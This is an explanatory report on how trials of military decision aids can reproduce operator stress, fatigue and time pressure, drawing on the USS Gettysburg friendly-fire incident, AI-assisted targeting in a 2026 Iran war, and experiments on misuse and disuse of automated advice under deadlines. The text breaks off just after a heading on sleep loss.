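# Reproducing stress, fatigue and time pressure in trials of military decision aids

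## What pressures do operators of military decision aids face, and why reproduce them in trials?

A military decision aid is software, with or without artificial intelligence, that recommends an identification, a plan or an action to a human operator, who then decides. Some aids label the aircraft on a warship's screens as friendly or hostile, and others propose lists of buildings to strike. Armed forces test these aids in trials before relying on them in war, but trials are much less stressful than war. The operators have usually slept, and they know that nobody will die if they make a mistake. To narrow this gap, experimenters impose stressors, which are conditions meant to strain the operator, such as a deadline, a night without sleep, loud noise or the threat of an electric shock. They then study whether strain changes what operators do with the aid's advice. Accidents raise the same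 question but rarely settle it, as a US Navy case from the Red Sea shows.

### The USS Gettysburg, 22 December 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18F Super Hornet. The cruiser was responsible for the air defence of the ships around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, whose jets had just attacked the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. The Houthis fired back with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the cruiser's crew had expected, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. A US official told TWZ that the carrier group destroyed two cruise missiles and two attack drones around that time (*F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*).

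Commanders had switched some of the strike jets to hunting drones and missiles, and then ordered them home. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) describes several problems that coincided as the jets flew back. A new watch was taking over in the Gettysburg's combat information center, the room from which the crew tracks aircraft and fires weapons. A helicopter was landing on the ship, which reduced the coverage of its main radar. The Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) system, which identifies friendly aircraft automatically, malfunctioned, as did the radar of the surveillance aircraft overhead. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the sailors who had just come on watch did not know about the IFF fault. The jets appeared on their screens as "unknown", and the team mistook them for cruise missiles.

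Between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Coordinated Universal Time on 21 December, the cruiser fired two missiles, according to Air Force Times. The first destroyed a jet after its two crew members had ejected. The second passed one or two plane-lengths behind another jet. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it. Somebody called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire.

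The Navy released its investigation in December 2025, with much of the 152-page report blacked out. Its main findings concern training and command. According to U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the group lacked cohesion, and the cruiser Gettysburg had trained too little with the rest of the group and lacked "forceful backup", the Navy's term for sailors stepping in when a colleague is about to make a mistake. The Gettysburg had operated with the group on seven of the 45 days before the incident. The investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent".

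The investigators also found that the crew relied too heavily on the ship's systems. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* describes this as over-reliance on the accuracy of the technology's information, and an Associated Press report, *Stress of Houthi Combat Was a Key Factor in Series of Costly Navy Mishaps* (2025), adds that the technology had already been giving trouble. The investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16, the radio network over which ships and aircraft share their positions, were working. This is a slightly unusual case of following a machine's advice, because in the published accounts no software recommended a shot. The crew seems to have relied on a missing label. Working IFF identifies a friendly jet as friendly, so a crew that believes IFF is working can take the absence of a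 label as evidence of an enemy.

The public record contains much less about strain. The investigators wrote that "physiological and psychological factors" may have reduced the watch team's ability to understand what was happening, as quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. Business Insider, whose reporters reviewed the report before its release, wrote that crew fatigue may have played a role. The press accounts contain no hours of sleep for the watch team, no measurement of stress, and no estimate of how much either one changed the decision. The Navy did not mention fatigue in its own summary of the Gettysburg case. The Associated Press did report extreme sleep loss in the same strike group, but in the carrier's captain and navigator. The investigators also concluded that sailors across the group had enough information and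 time to prevent the shootdown, which counts against haste as the explanation.

Investigators can go further than this when they have the evidence. After another Super Hornet from the Truman went into the sea in May 2025 because an arresting cable failed, investigators wrote that fatigue contributed to the crew's cutting corners on maintenance. After the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a merchant ship in 2017, the National Transportation Safety Board found that the bridge team had averaged nearly five hours of sleep in the previous 24, according to Seapower's *Fatigue at Sea*. That figure shows that the team was short of sleep, but not whether a rested team would have avoided the collision.

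A trial can compare tired and rested operators under otherwise similar conditions. Nobody can do this with a real event like the Gettysburg incident, in which the crew also had faulty IFF, a new watch and thin training. In a trial, the experimenters decide who sleeps, know which of the aid's recommendations are wrong, and can put many operators through the same scenario.

### The tempo of targeting in the 2026 war with Iran

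Pressure also comes from the pace at which software lets a headquarters work. In the first 24 hours of the war that began on 28 February 2026, the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran with help from the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built by Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says that was ten times what had been possible before Maven. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported that the total passed 2,000 within a week, and a White House count cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* put it above 13,000 after 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said in remarks carried by DefenseScoop that people would always make the final decision to shoot, while AI could turn work that took hours or days into seconds.

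A thousand targets a day across a whole military force averages one every 86 seconds. That interval is not a measure of how long each operator had to think, because many people work in parallel and planners can prepare targets long before a war starts. The accounts do not include how long an approver typically looked at a target or how often approvers refused targets.

After a strike hit a girls' school beside an Iranian naval base and killed about 175 people, an article in Defense One (2026) took it as a sign that Maven lets targeting run faster than people can validate the steps. In September, witnesses told Congress that a human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026). Jon Lindsay, a former naval intelligence officer who studies military technology, is more doubtful about blaming the software. In an essay republished by Georgia Tech (2026), he allows that the school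 strike could have come from an intelligence failure, and argues that organisations explain the successes and failures of decision aids better than technology does. One strike cannot decide between these views, but both sides make claims about what approvers do when recommendations arrive quickly, and a trial can examine that behaviour.

### Time pressure, fatigue, acute stress and workload

The phrase "under pressure" covers at least four different conditions that an operator can face, and a trial that produces one of them may not produce the others.

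Operators are under time pressure when they have less time for a decision than they would choose to take. This depends on the person as well as the time available, since thirty seconds is plenty for somebody who needs ten. Workload is the amount of mental work a task demands, such as tracking contacts, following radio circuits and comparing screens. An analyst reconciling six conflicting reports about one building, with no deadline, has a heavy workload but no time pressure. A sentry who has five seconds to decide about a single approaching car is under time pressure with a light workload.

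Fatigue is lowered capacity caused by lost sleep, the hour of the night or long work on one task, and testers need to keep these causes apart. The body's daily rhythm affects memory and speed of thought, so a sailor who slept well in the afternoon may still be slow at four in the morning. Fatigue can also occur without stress or time pressure, as when someone who has been awake for thirty hours sits through a watch with no deadline, little to do and nothing to fear.

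Acute stress is a brief physical and mental response to threat in which the heart beats faster, the hormone cortisol rises and the person feels anxious. It can occur separately from time pressure. Soldiers sheltering from a missile attack can be acutely stressed with no task to do, while a student who has four seconds to classify each shape on a laptop may be badly rushed but calm.

Stress, fatigue and time pressure can worsen one another. A tired operator works more slowly, so a deadline that was comfortable at noon can create time pressure at night. But the link is too unreliable for testers to assume. They need a manipulation check, which measures whether the stressor produced the intended state. For example, they might record heart rate to check for acute stress or log hours slept to check for fatigue.

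On the Gettysburg, the hour and the preceding attack make fatigue and acute stress plausible. Failing sensors and conflicting messages make a heavy workload likely. The new watch had just sat down, so long work at the console is an unlikely factor, although its members may have been awake for most of the evening's fighting. Time pressure has the weakest support, given the finding that there was enough time. Giving rested volunteers a ten-second deadline would therefore be a poor way to recreate that night, because it would add time pressure and leave out fatigue.

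### How to tell whether reliance got worse

Trust is what the operator feels or says about the aid, and experimenters usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is what the operator does with the advice. The two often go together, but an operator may accept a recommendation they distrust because there is no time to check it, or check every item from an aid they trust completely because the rules require it. The Gettysburg's crew may be an example. Several watchstanders told investigators that IFF failed often, as TWZ reported, so at least some of the crew had reason to distrust it, yet the ship still fired based on a picture that depended on IFF. A questionnaire about IFF that week might have drawn many complaints without predicting what the crew would do.

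Two rates measure errors in an operator's reliance on an aid. The misuse rate is the share of the aid's wrong recommendations that the operator accepts, and the disuse rate is the share of its correct recommendations that the operator rejects. Suppose an aid makes 40 recommendations, 32 correct and 8 wrong, and each is a choice between two answers, so rejecting a wrong recommendation gives a correct decision.

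| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted, of 32 | 32 | 30 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted, of 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Agreement with the aid | 36 of 40 (90%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Disuse rate | 0% | 6.25% |
| Misuse rate | 50% | 75% |
| Correct decisions | 36 of 40 (90%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |

Suppose two operators, A and B, each agree 90% of the time with an aid that is right 80% of the time. A is right in 90% of cases and B in 80%, so B does no better than someone who accepts all the aid's advice unread. If A and B are the same person, first rested and then after a night awake, a tester who recorded only agreement would report that sleep loss had no effect on reliance.

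The algebra shows why this can happen. Write *p* for the share of recommendations that are right, *m* for the misuse rate and *d* for the disuse rate. Then:

- agreement = *p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*m*
- correct decisions = *p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *m*)

More misuse (accepting wrong advice) raises operators' agreement with the aid, and more disuse (rejecting correct advice) lowers it, so agreement can stay the same while the share of correct decisions falls. In the example, the aid is correct in 80% of cases (*p* = 0.8). If misuse rises by 25 percentage points, agreement rises by 5 points, and a 6.25-point rise in disuse cancels that increase. Agreement is then unchanged, but the share of correct decisions has fallen by 10 points.

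The tester therefore has to know which recommendations were wrong, and needs enough wrong ones to measure a misuse rate. An accurate aid may not produce enough, since one that is right 99% of the time would average fewer than one mistake in 40 recommendations. Experimenters therefore insert wrong recommendations, called planted errors, to see whether the operator catches them. Even with eight planted errors, missing one more raises a person's misuse rate by 12.5 percentage points.

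### Two rival predictions

There are good reasons to expect strain to make operators follow an aid more, and also good reasons to expect the reverse.

Strain may make operators follow an aid more often, because checking its advice takes effort. To check a recommendation, the operator has to find the underlying data, read it and form a separate opinion, while accepting it takes one keystroke. If strain makes effort scarcer or more unpleasant, people should save it where they most easily can, and the aid offers an answer that is usually right. On this effort-saving account, the misuse rate and overall agreement with the aid rise under strain. Disuse should fall or stay the same, since people who have stopped checking find fewer reasons to object. Researchers call the tendency to give automated advice too much weight automation bias, and the effort-saving account implies that strain makes it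 worse.

The psychologist Robert Hockey's theory of compensatory control suggests otherwise. It proposes that people under strain protect their main task by putting more effort into it and neglect lesser tasks. An operator who regards correct identification as the main task would then check the aid at least as carefully as before, so misuse would stay level or fall. The strain would instead show in lesser tasks left undone, such as filling in a log or answering a radio call, and in how exhausted the operator feels afterwards. A trial that measured only identifications would record good performance and miss these effects.

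Under compensatory control, operators protect checking if they think their main task is to get each target right, but checking is among the first things they drop if they think it is to keep up with the queue. In the second case, compensatory control could produce the same pattern that the effort-saving account predicts. This makes the theory hard to refute, because a researcher can always decide after the trial which task the operators were protecting. A fair test has to fix the priority beforehand and tell the operators what it is.

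Operator B's misuse and disuse of the aid both rose, as B got worse at telling good advice from bad. This fits neither prediction neatly, because B did not simply rely on the aid more or protect the main task. Strain could plausibly have this effect too, and only a trial that reports both misuse and disuse rates would detect it.

If strain makes operators rely too heavily on an aid, a trial with rested, unhurried operators will understate how many of the aid's errors get through in war. If strain makes them check the aid more, the same trial will overstate that number, and a commander might reject a useful aid or add safeguards that slow everyone down. Experiments have supported both predictions. The findings conflict less than they seem to, because extra effort helps only when operators have time to use it. A tired operator with ten minutes can reread the sensor data, but one with four seconds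 cannot.

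## Does a shorter deadline make operators follow the aid more?

Researchers disagree about how settled the answer is. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) described people's response to AI assistance under time pressure as an open question. *Offloading Score* (2026), which proposes a measure of how much programmers rely on AI tools, treated the answer as known. In its experiment, 20 people had one hour for a coding task and another 20 had four hours. The researchers reasoned that a valid measure should give the one-hour group higher scores, because of "robust evidence" that time pressure increases reliance.

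Hurried people usually follow an aid more often overall. It is much less certain that they also accept more of its mistakes, and several experiments have found no increase. The findings differ partly because experimenters shorten the time in different ways and partly because they count different things as reliance.

### Three ways to compress time

Most experimenters put a deadline on each decision. The screen shows a case and a countdown, and the next case appears when the time runs out. This treats everybody alike and is easy to repeat, but the operator cannot save time on an easy case and spend it on a hard one. A variant limits only how long people can see the case. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) removed pairs of faces from the screen after two, five or ten seconds, then let people take as long as they liked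 to answer. This restricts the evidence people can gather but leaves them plenty of time to think about the aid's advice.

A second method is to make events arrive faster, which is closer to what worries critics of rapid targeting. *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation* treats time as one of three things people need for meaningful control over a weapon, and argues that the volume and tempo of recommendations erode that time. If twelve recommendations reach an operator in an hour, each gets five minutes on average, and if sixty arrive, each gets one. The operator can still spend ten seconds on most of them and ten minutes on one that looks odd. That freedom is realistic, but it means the experimenters no longer control how long anybody spends on a planted error, so they have to log when the operator opens and closes each item. A faster stream also raises workload as well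 as time pressure. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, note that pathologists feel rushed because of the number of cases waiting, whereas their own experiment used a ten-second countdown, and they list this difference among the possible reasons for one of their null results.

Experimenters can also change the task late in a scenario. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues did this in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, using a simulation in which participants assigned Tomahawk missiles to planned missions. Participants had five minutes, which pilot runs had shown to be comfortable. In the hurried scenario, a message from headquarters reversed the priorities of the missions after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to redo the plan. Participants could ask the aid for a complete plan at any point. Its plans always paired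 missions with missiles that had the right warhead and navigation equipment, but the plans were usually not the best available.

The researchers recruited 18 people, mostly MIT students, and analysed data from 16 after software faults spoiled two sets. Everyone did both scenarios. The odds of calling on the aid more often were twice as high in the hurried scenario, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.16 to 3.42. The scenarios did not differ significantly in the quality of the plans or in the sequences of browsing, evaluating and selecting that people used to build them.

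This result is hard to interpret because the message left people with 90 seconds and also made their existing plan obsolete. Even with plenty of time, they would have had a reason to press the button again, since they now had a second plan to make. Boussemart and colleagues checked that the two scenarios went similarly in the first three and a half minutes, which suggests that one was not simply harder than the other. To separate the effect of time pressure from that of replanning, they would have needed another group that received the new priorities and a fresh five minutes. The experiment also has no misuse rate, because asking for a plan is different from accepting it and the aid made no outright errors.

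In interviews afterwards, several participants said they should have used the aid after the priorities changed, but had been under too much pressure to think of it. Others refused to use an unfamiliar algorithm that the experimenters had described as suboptimal. The participant with the best score in the hurried scenario considered the aid's plan good enough, accepted it and changed one pair of missiles. A sudden change can therefore also keep people from using an aid if they stick with the method they were already using.

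### How short is a short deadline?

Whether a deadline puts people under time pressure depends on how long they take without one. In face-matching experiments without time pressure, the average person answers in five to six seconds. Hua and colleagues' ten-second deadline therefore left time to spare, the five-second deadline allowed about the usual time, and only the two-second deadline clearly rushed people. An experimenter who compared only five seconds with ten could have concluded that time pressure makes no difference, even though neither deadline imposed much of it.

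The same deadline can also be tight for one item and generous for another. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021), 45 novices searched X-rays of bags for guns and knives, with either five or ten seconds per bag. With ten seconds, correct answers took about 3.1 seconds on average when the bag held a weapon and 6.5 seconds when it did not, since searchers can stop when they find a weapon but have to look through the whole of a harmless bag. Five seconds was therefore ample for the typical bag with a weapon but too short for the typical harmless one. If an aid's mistakes fall mostly on the slow items, an average time for the whole task won't show how little time people had to catch them. Testers could time each kind of item in a pilot session with no deadline, then set the deadline at, say, half that time.

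The scoring of missed deadlines matters just as much. Rieger and colleagues told participants that running out of time would count as answering "no threat". Doing nothing therefore counted as a correct answer on a harmless bag and as a miss on a bag with a weapon. One participant in the five-second group appears to have let the time run out on every harmless bag. Missed weapons rose by 9.4 percentage points under the shorter deadline and false alarms by only 4.0, and the scoring rule may account for some of that difference.

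A shorter deadline may also distort the measurement of reliance. Eight of the aid's nine mistakes in each block of 60 bags were false alarms, in which it flagged a harmless bag. Anyone who ran out of time on one of those bags was recorded as rejecting wrong advice. A shorter deadline could therefore lower the misuse rate even if nobody checked more carefully. If timeouts counted as acceptance, they would bias the misuse rate upward instead.

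Some experimenters drop the cases that operators don't answer in time. In the drone-strike experiment in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), the software moved on when time expired, and the researchers do not report how often that happened. If people ran out of time mainly on the hardest scenarios, the remaining decisions were easier under the short deadline than under the long one. Testers can avoid this problem by reporting acceptances, rejections and missed deadlines separately, for right and for wrong advice.

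### Experiments in which hurried people leaned on the aid

The best-known evidence that time pressure makes people rely more on an aid comes from a simulated drone task. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) asked people to detect targets with an aid, and varied the aid's reliability and the time available. People with less time to evaluate the aid's recommendations were more likely to depend on it. This improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was unreliable. *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* (2023) links such findings to a shift from deliberate to intuitive judgement when mental resources run short.

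A follow-up study, *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010), suggests that the habit of following the aid can persist after time pressure is removed. In the study, 72 students at New Mexico State University completed two sessions with an aid that was right 95% of the time. Some had to hurry in both sessions, some in neither, and some in only one. Those who had hurried in the first session did equally well in the second whether or not they still had to hurry. They had found that complying with the aid worked well, and they kept complying when they had time to overrule it.

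When a trial tests the same people with and without a deadline, someone who learns to follow the aid under pressure may keep doing so in the unhurried condition, which shrinks the difference between the conditions. Varying the order across participants spreads this carry-over evenly but does not remove it.

Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, provide the most direct evidence that a shorter deadline can lead operators to miss more of an aid's errors. Their participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to choose the best uncrewed vehicle for each mission by accepting or rejecting an aid's advice. With 12 seconds, they used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. Salatino and colleagues, who review the experiment, add that participants detected fewer of the aid's errors under the shorter deadline,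 so their misuse rate was higher.

Tatasciore and Loft also tested a popular remedy, transparency, which means showing people more of how the aid arrived at its advice. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, a study with a similar vehicle task, the sparser display showed how much weight the aid gave each capability of a vehicle, such as fuel consumption, and the fuller display added how the aid had made its calculations. In Tatasciore and Loft's experiment, more transparency improved accuracy overall and raised people's trust in the aid, but it did not offset the harm done by the shorter deadline. This seems unsurprising, since people had to read the explanation within the same 12 seconds.

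### More weight on the advice, but no clear rise in accepted errors

Two recent experiments measured how far people moved towards an aid's advice and how often its mistakes misled them. The two measures led to different conclusions in both experiments.

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology specialists, most with more than 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Each judged 20 images alone and then, at least two weeks later, again with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half of the images came with the ten-second countdown. The AI's mistakes were real, because it was a working model that was accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on many of the others.

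The researchers calculated the weight that each specialist gave to the AI as follows:

weight = |final − first| ÷ (|final − first| + |final − AI|)

A weight of zero means the specialist ignored the AI's estimate, and a weight of one means they adopted it. A specialist who first estimated 30%, saw the AI's estimate of 50% and settled on 40% would have a weight of 10 ÷ (10 + 10), or 0.5. The average weight was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference.

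This is a modest shift, and some of it may be noise. The formula ignores direction, so a specialist who moved from 30% down to 20%, away from the AI's 50%, would still get a weight of 0.25. People also tend to give slightly different answers when they judge the same image twice, and probably more so in a hurry. In a regression that accounts for direction, the AI's weight also rose under the countdown, from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight of the specialist's own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. This could partly reflect less reliable first estimates, which would predict the second ones less well with or without advice. A comparison group that judged the images twice without the AI would have helped to settle the matter.

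To identify accepted mistakes, Rosbach and colleagues checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that one kind of genetic test requires. They counted the cases in which a specialist had been right alone and then went wrong along with the AI, and found 19 among 280 estimates without the countdown and 19 among 280 with it. (This 7% is lower than a misuse rate would be, because the 280 include estimates on which the AI was right.) In these cases, the final estimate was off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, and the researchers conclude that time pressure made the bias more severe. However, with 19 cases in each condition and errors that varied by nearly 20 points, chance could easily produce a gap of eight points.

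Hua and colleagues recruited 129 people online to judge whether two photographs showed the same person. Participants gave their own answer, saw the answer of a simulated facial recognition system, and then gave a final answer. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

| | 2 seconds to look | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before advice | 62.8% | 65.5% | 67.6% |
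| Correct after advice | 77.6% | 79.3% | 79.8% |
| Answers changed after advice | 17.7% | 17.0% | 14.8% |
| Relative fall in accuracy when the aid was wrong | 44.4% | 45.3% | 31.1% |

(The figures before advice follow from the averages that Hua and colleagues report.)

People changed their answers significantly more often after a two-second look than after a ten-second one, and they gained more from the aid. But the researchers note that hurried people had more to change. Their first answers were worse, so they disagreed with the aid more often. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that people deferred to the aid in a little under half of their disagreements with it at both durations. Hurried people may therefore have been hardly more willing to defer than unhurried ones.

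When the aid was wrong, accuracy fell further after shorter looks, but the effect of time was not statistically significant. Each participant saw only two planted errors in each condition, so the study could easily have missed a real increase in following the aid. Confidence had a much clearer effect. On planted errors, participants who had been guessing switched to the aid's wrong answer 33% of the time, compared with 6.7% for those who had been definite.

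### Drone strikes in four seconds

The experiment closest to a military targeting decision produced different results from those of Tatasciore and Loft. At the Royal Military Academy in Brussels, Salatino and colleagues had 36 cadets and officers play drone operators who decided whether to attack a group of enemies. Participants had 15 seconds to decide in half of the trials and four seconds in the other half. Under each deadline, they received an AI's recommendation in half of the trials. In some scenarios, an attack was either clearly justified or clearly ruled out. In the rest, which the researchers call moral trials, an attack would endanger civilians or infrastructure, while holding back could endanger allied troops. After each choice, participants saw a picture of the outcome and rated how responsible they felt on a scale from −100 to 100.

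Participants attacked in 95.8% of the clear cases for attack, 1.8% of the clear cases against, and 60.3% of the moral trials. The researchers report no effect of the deadline or the AI on how often people attacked. People did feel less responsible with the AI (an average of 69.1, compared with 75.2 when deciding alone) and under the short deadline (70.8, compared with 73.3 under the long one). These differences are statistically significant but small on a 200-point scale.

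Salatino and colleagues suggest that the drop under the short deadline supports the idea that time pressure may lead to overreliance. This support is weak because a person can feel less responsible for a rushed decision without having followed anyone's advice, and the average includes trials without an AI. The share of attacks is also a poor measure of reliance. If the AI recommended attack in some moral trials and restraint in others, following it more closely would lead to more attacks in the first group and fewer in the second, and the average might not change. The paper reports neither a rate of agreement with the AI nor a misuse rate.

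*Split-Second Decisions*, a later preprint from the project, tested whether time pressure makes operators follow the AI more. Cadets and officers again played drone operators under high or low time pressure, and some of the AI's suggestions were "obviously wrong". With AI assistance, participants became more likely to follow wrong and morally questionable recommendations. This effect was no larger under high time pressure, and time pressure alone did not significantly change their decisions. Participants again felt less responsible with the AI, especially when time was short, although they seemed to regain some sense of responsibility when the AI was wrong.

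The two reports may describe the same participants. Both used cadets and officers in the same role, and both used 15 clear cases for attack, 15 clear cases against and 15 moral scenarios. But neither the preprint's abstract nor its supplement gives the number of participants, so the overlap is unconfirmed. Treating the two as one body of evidence is safer than counting the preprint as an independent replication.

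*Split-Second Decisions* also describes how the researchers chose the scenarios. Five expert officers sorted 128 situations and rated 55 as morally demanding. Five other officers then said whether they would attack in each of the 55, and the researchers kept 15 in which at least one officer would have attacked. The officers chose to attack only 20% of the time. If the 2025 experiment used the same scenarios, its participants chose to attack about three times as often as the officers, which raises some doubt about how well the task captured experienced military judgement.

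### Why the results differ

Some of the conflict comes from comparing different measures. Rice and colleagues measured dependence on the aid in general, and Rosbach and colleagues measured the weight that people gave it. The null results from the pathologists, the face matchers and the Brussels officers concern how people responded to the aid's mistakes. When an aid is usually right, most of any extra compliance will be with correct advice. Hua and colleagues showed participants 24 correct recommendations and two wrong ones at each viewing time, so the experiment had far more chances to detect a change in how people responded to correct advice than to wrong advice.

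The mistakes also differed in how easy they were to see. Four seconds may be enough to notice that an aid has recommended bombing a position full of civilians with no enemies in it. Tatasciore and Loft's participants had to compare vehicles on several capabilities to find a mistake, and halving their time plausibly cut the comparison short. On this explanation, a deadline raises the misuse rate only when checking takes longer than the deadline allows. This fits both experiments well, but it doesn't explain why people in Brussels followed obviously wrong advice at all. They may have deferred to the AI or assumed that it had information they lacked, and more time would not have prevented either. None of these experiments reports a direct test, which would plant both obvious and subtle errors under both deadlines.

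Easy tasks can hide an effect too. The Brussels participants made nearly perfect decisions in the clear cases, which left little room for time pressure to make them worse. In an earlier version of Hua and colleagues' experiment, the results were in the predicted direction but not statistically significant despite a large sample, probably because people were already so accurate without help. The researchers then switched to a harder set of faces. But near-perfect performance cannot explain the lack of an effect in the Brussels moral trials, where people attacked 60% of the time and time pressure could have raised or lowered that rate.

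It is also unclear how much pressure the four-second deadline created. Participants reviewed the details of the scenario before receiving the AI's recommendation, and the published method does not make clear whether the clock was running while they read. If it started afterwards, four seconds would have been plenty of time to press a button. Salatino and colleagues report no manipulation check, such as a rating of how rushed participants felt, that could settle this.

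The aid's reliability may also affect whether people follow it more under a shorter deadline. Rieger and colleagues' baggage experiment found no sign that people relied on the aid more with five seconds than with ten. Accuracy fell from 90.4% to 83.7% with the shorter deadline, with or without the aid. The researchers offer two possible reasons why their result differs from those of Rice's group: the earlier experiments put people under much greater time pressure, and the baggage aid was right only 85% of the time. Participants were slightly more accurate without the aid (88.3%) than with it (86.3%), so it was sensible not to rely on it.

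However, reliability alone does not explain why the findings differ. Rice and colleagues found that time pressure increased dependence and that reliability determined whether this helped or hurt. The aid in the vehicle task of *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* was right only 75% of the time. If Tatasciore and Loft's aid was about as accurate, time pressure made people miss the errors of an aid that was less accurate than the baggage aid. The effect may depend on how well the aid does the particular task compared with the person.

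The baggage experiment also gives some support to Hockey's theory of compensatory control, because its participants worked harder under pressure. They uncovered 14.7% of the image per second with the five-second limit, compared with 11.3% with the ten-second limit, but still missed more weapons with the shorter limit. Boussemart and colleagues, reviewing older research, describe the same pattern, in which people under time pressure first speed up, then concentrate on what seems most important, and may end up ignoring some information.

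*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) found that pressure made people better or worse at telling when to take an AI's advice, depending on the conditions. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with the AI as a second opinion. The researchers applied pressure through bonuses, deductions from pay, and bonuses for correct answers within a time limit.

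### Advice before or after the operator's own look

An aid can show its recommendation immediately or only after the operator has examined the evidence. Rieger and Manzey (2020) tested both arrangements in two baggage-screening experiments, giving participants 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray. Participants worked without an aid, with a highly reliable aid, or with a less reliable one.

When the advice came before the inspection, the shorter time reduced performance with and without an aid, but when it came afterwards, only people working alone did worse. Rieger and Manzey conclude that an aid can reduce the effect of time pressure, but only if its advice follows the person's own assessment. This may be because early advice steers the search or replaces part of it, while people who receive late advice have already formed an opinion and reconsider it if the advice disagrees. However,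 the two timings were tested in separate experiments, so other differences between the experiments could have contributed.

Later researchers have cited this work for opposite claims. Rosbach and colleagues list it as evidence that people rely less on an aid when time is short, whereas Salatino and colleagues stress that participants agreed with many of the aid's incorrect recommendations. The main findings are about how well people performed. Performance alone cannot show which reading is right, because different mixtures of misuse and disuse can give the same score.

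Advice can influence people's judgement even when it comes late. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* describes two experiments in which participants identified enemies and civilian allies in simulated strikes and then heard an AI's opinion, which was random. Their accuracy fell by about 20%. The timing of the advice does not explain why the experiments on time pressure disagree. The face matchers and the Brussels participants both saw the advice late, but only the face matchers followed it more often under pressure.

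If the fielded aid labels a contact as soon as it appears on the screen, a military trial in which operators first form their own view tests a different system. Such a trial may make operators look less affected by time pressure than they would be in service.

### When following the aid unread improves results

People often do worse with an aid than the aid would do alone. Hua and colleagues' participants reached at most 79.8% accuracy with a system that was right 92.3% of the time, and Rieger and Manzey found a similar shortfall in most of their conditions. *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 people, attributes this common shortfall to a tendency to use aids too little. If an operator keeps overruling an aid that is more accurate than they are, a deadline that leaves no time to do so can help.

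Tunstall and Rice (2013), in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, write that in earlier research by Rice's group, people who had enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure, they complied with the aid and did as well as it or better. In their own experiment, Tunstall and Rice found that this benefit was smaller when targets were easy to find.

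A simple model shows why. Suppose an operator accepts a share *c* of the recommendations unread and judges the others alone, with accuracy *q*. The aid's accuracy is *p*. Then:

- correct decisions = *cp* + (1 − *c*)*q*

Accepting more recommendations unread improves the result whenever the aid's accuracy, *p*, is higher than the operator's own, *q*. A short deadline raises the share accepted unread, *c*, because operators have less time to check, and lowers *q* because hurried judgements are worse. With easy targets, *q* is already close to *p*, so accepting more recommendations unread gains little.

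The misuse rate follows from the same quantities. The operator accepts every wrong recommendation that they do not read, and some of those they do. If each case has two possible answers and the operator's errors are unrelated to the aid's, then:

- misuse rate = *c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *q*)
- disuse rate = (1 − *c*)(1 − *q*)

The following figures are invented to illustrate a strong effect of haste.

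| | Unhurried | Hurried |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations accepted unread | 30% | 80% |
| Accuracy of the operator's own judgement | 80% | 70% |
| Misuse rate | 44% | 86% |
| Disuse rate | 14% | 6% |
| Correct decisions if the aid is right 95% of the time | 84.5% | 90% |
| Correct decisions if the aid is right 60% of the time | 74% | 62% |

The operator behaves the same way with both aids. A shorter deadline raises the share of correct decisions by 5.5 percentage points with the good aid and lowers it by 12 points with the poor one. The misuse rate nearly doubles in both cases. In a trial that measured only correct decisions with the good aid, the shorter deadline would appear to improve performance, even though the operator had almost stopped catching errors.

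Whether the improvement is worth having depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose the good aid recommends 1,000 strikes, 950 on legitimate targets and 50 on people or places that should not be attacked. The unhurried operator rejects 133 legitimate targets and approves 22 wrongful strikes. The hurried operator rejects 57 legitimate targets and approves 43 wrongful strikes. Total errors fall from 155 to 100, but wrongful strikes rise by 21.

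## What does lack of sleep do to the way people use a decision aid?

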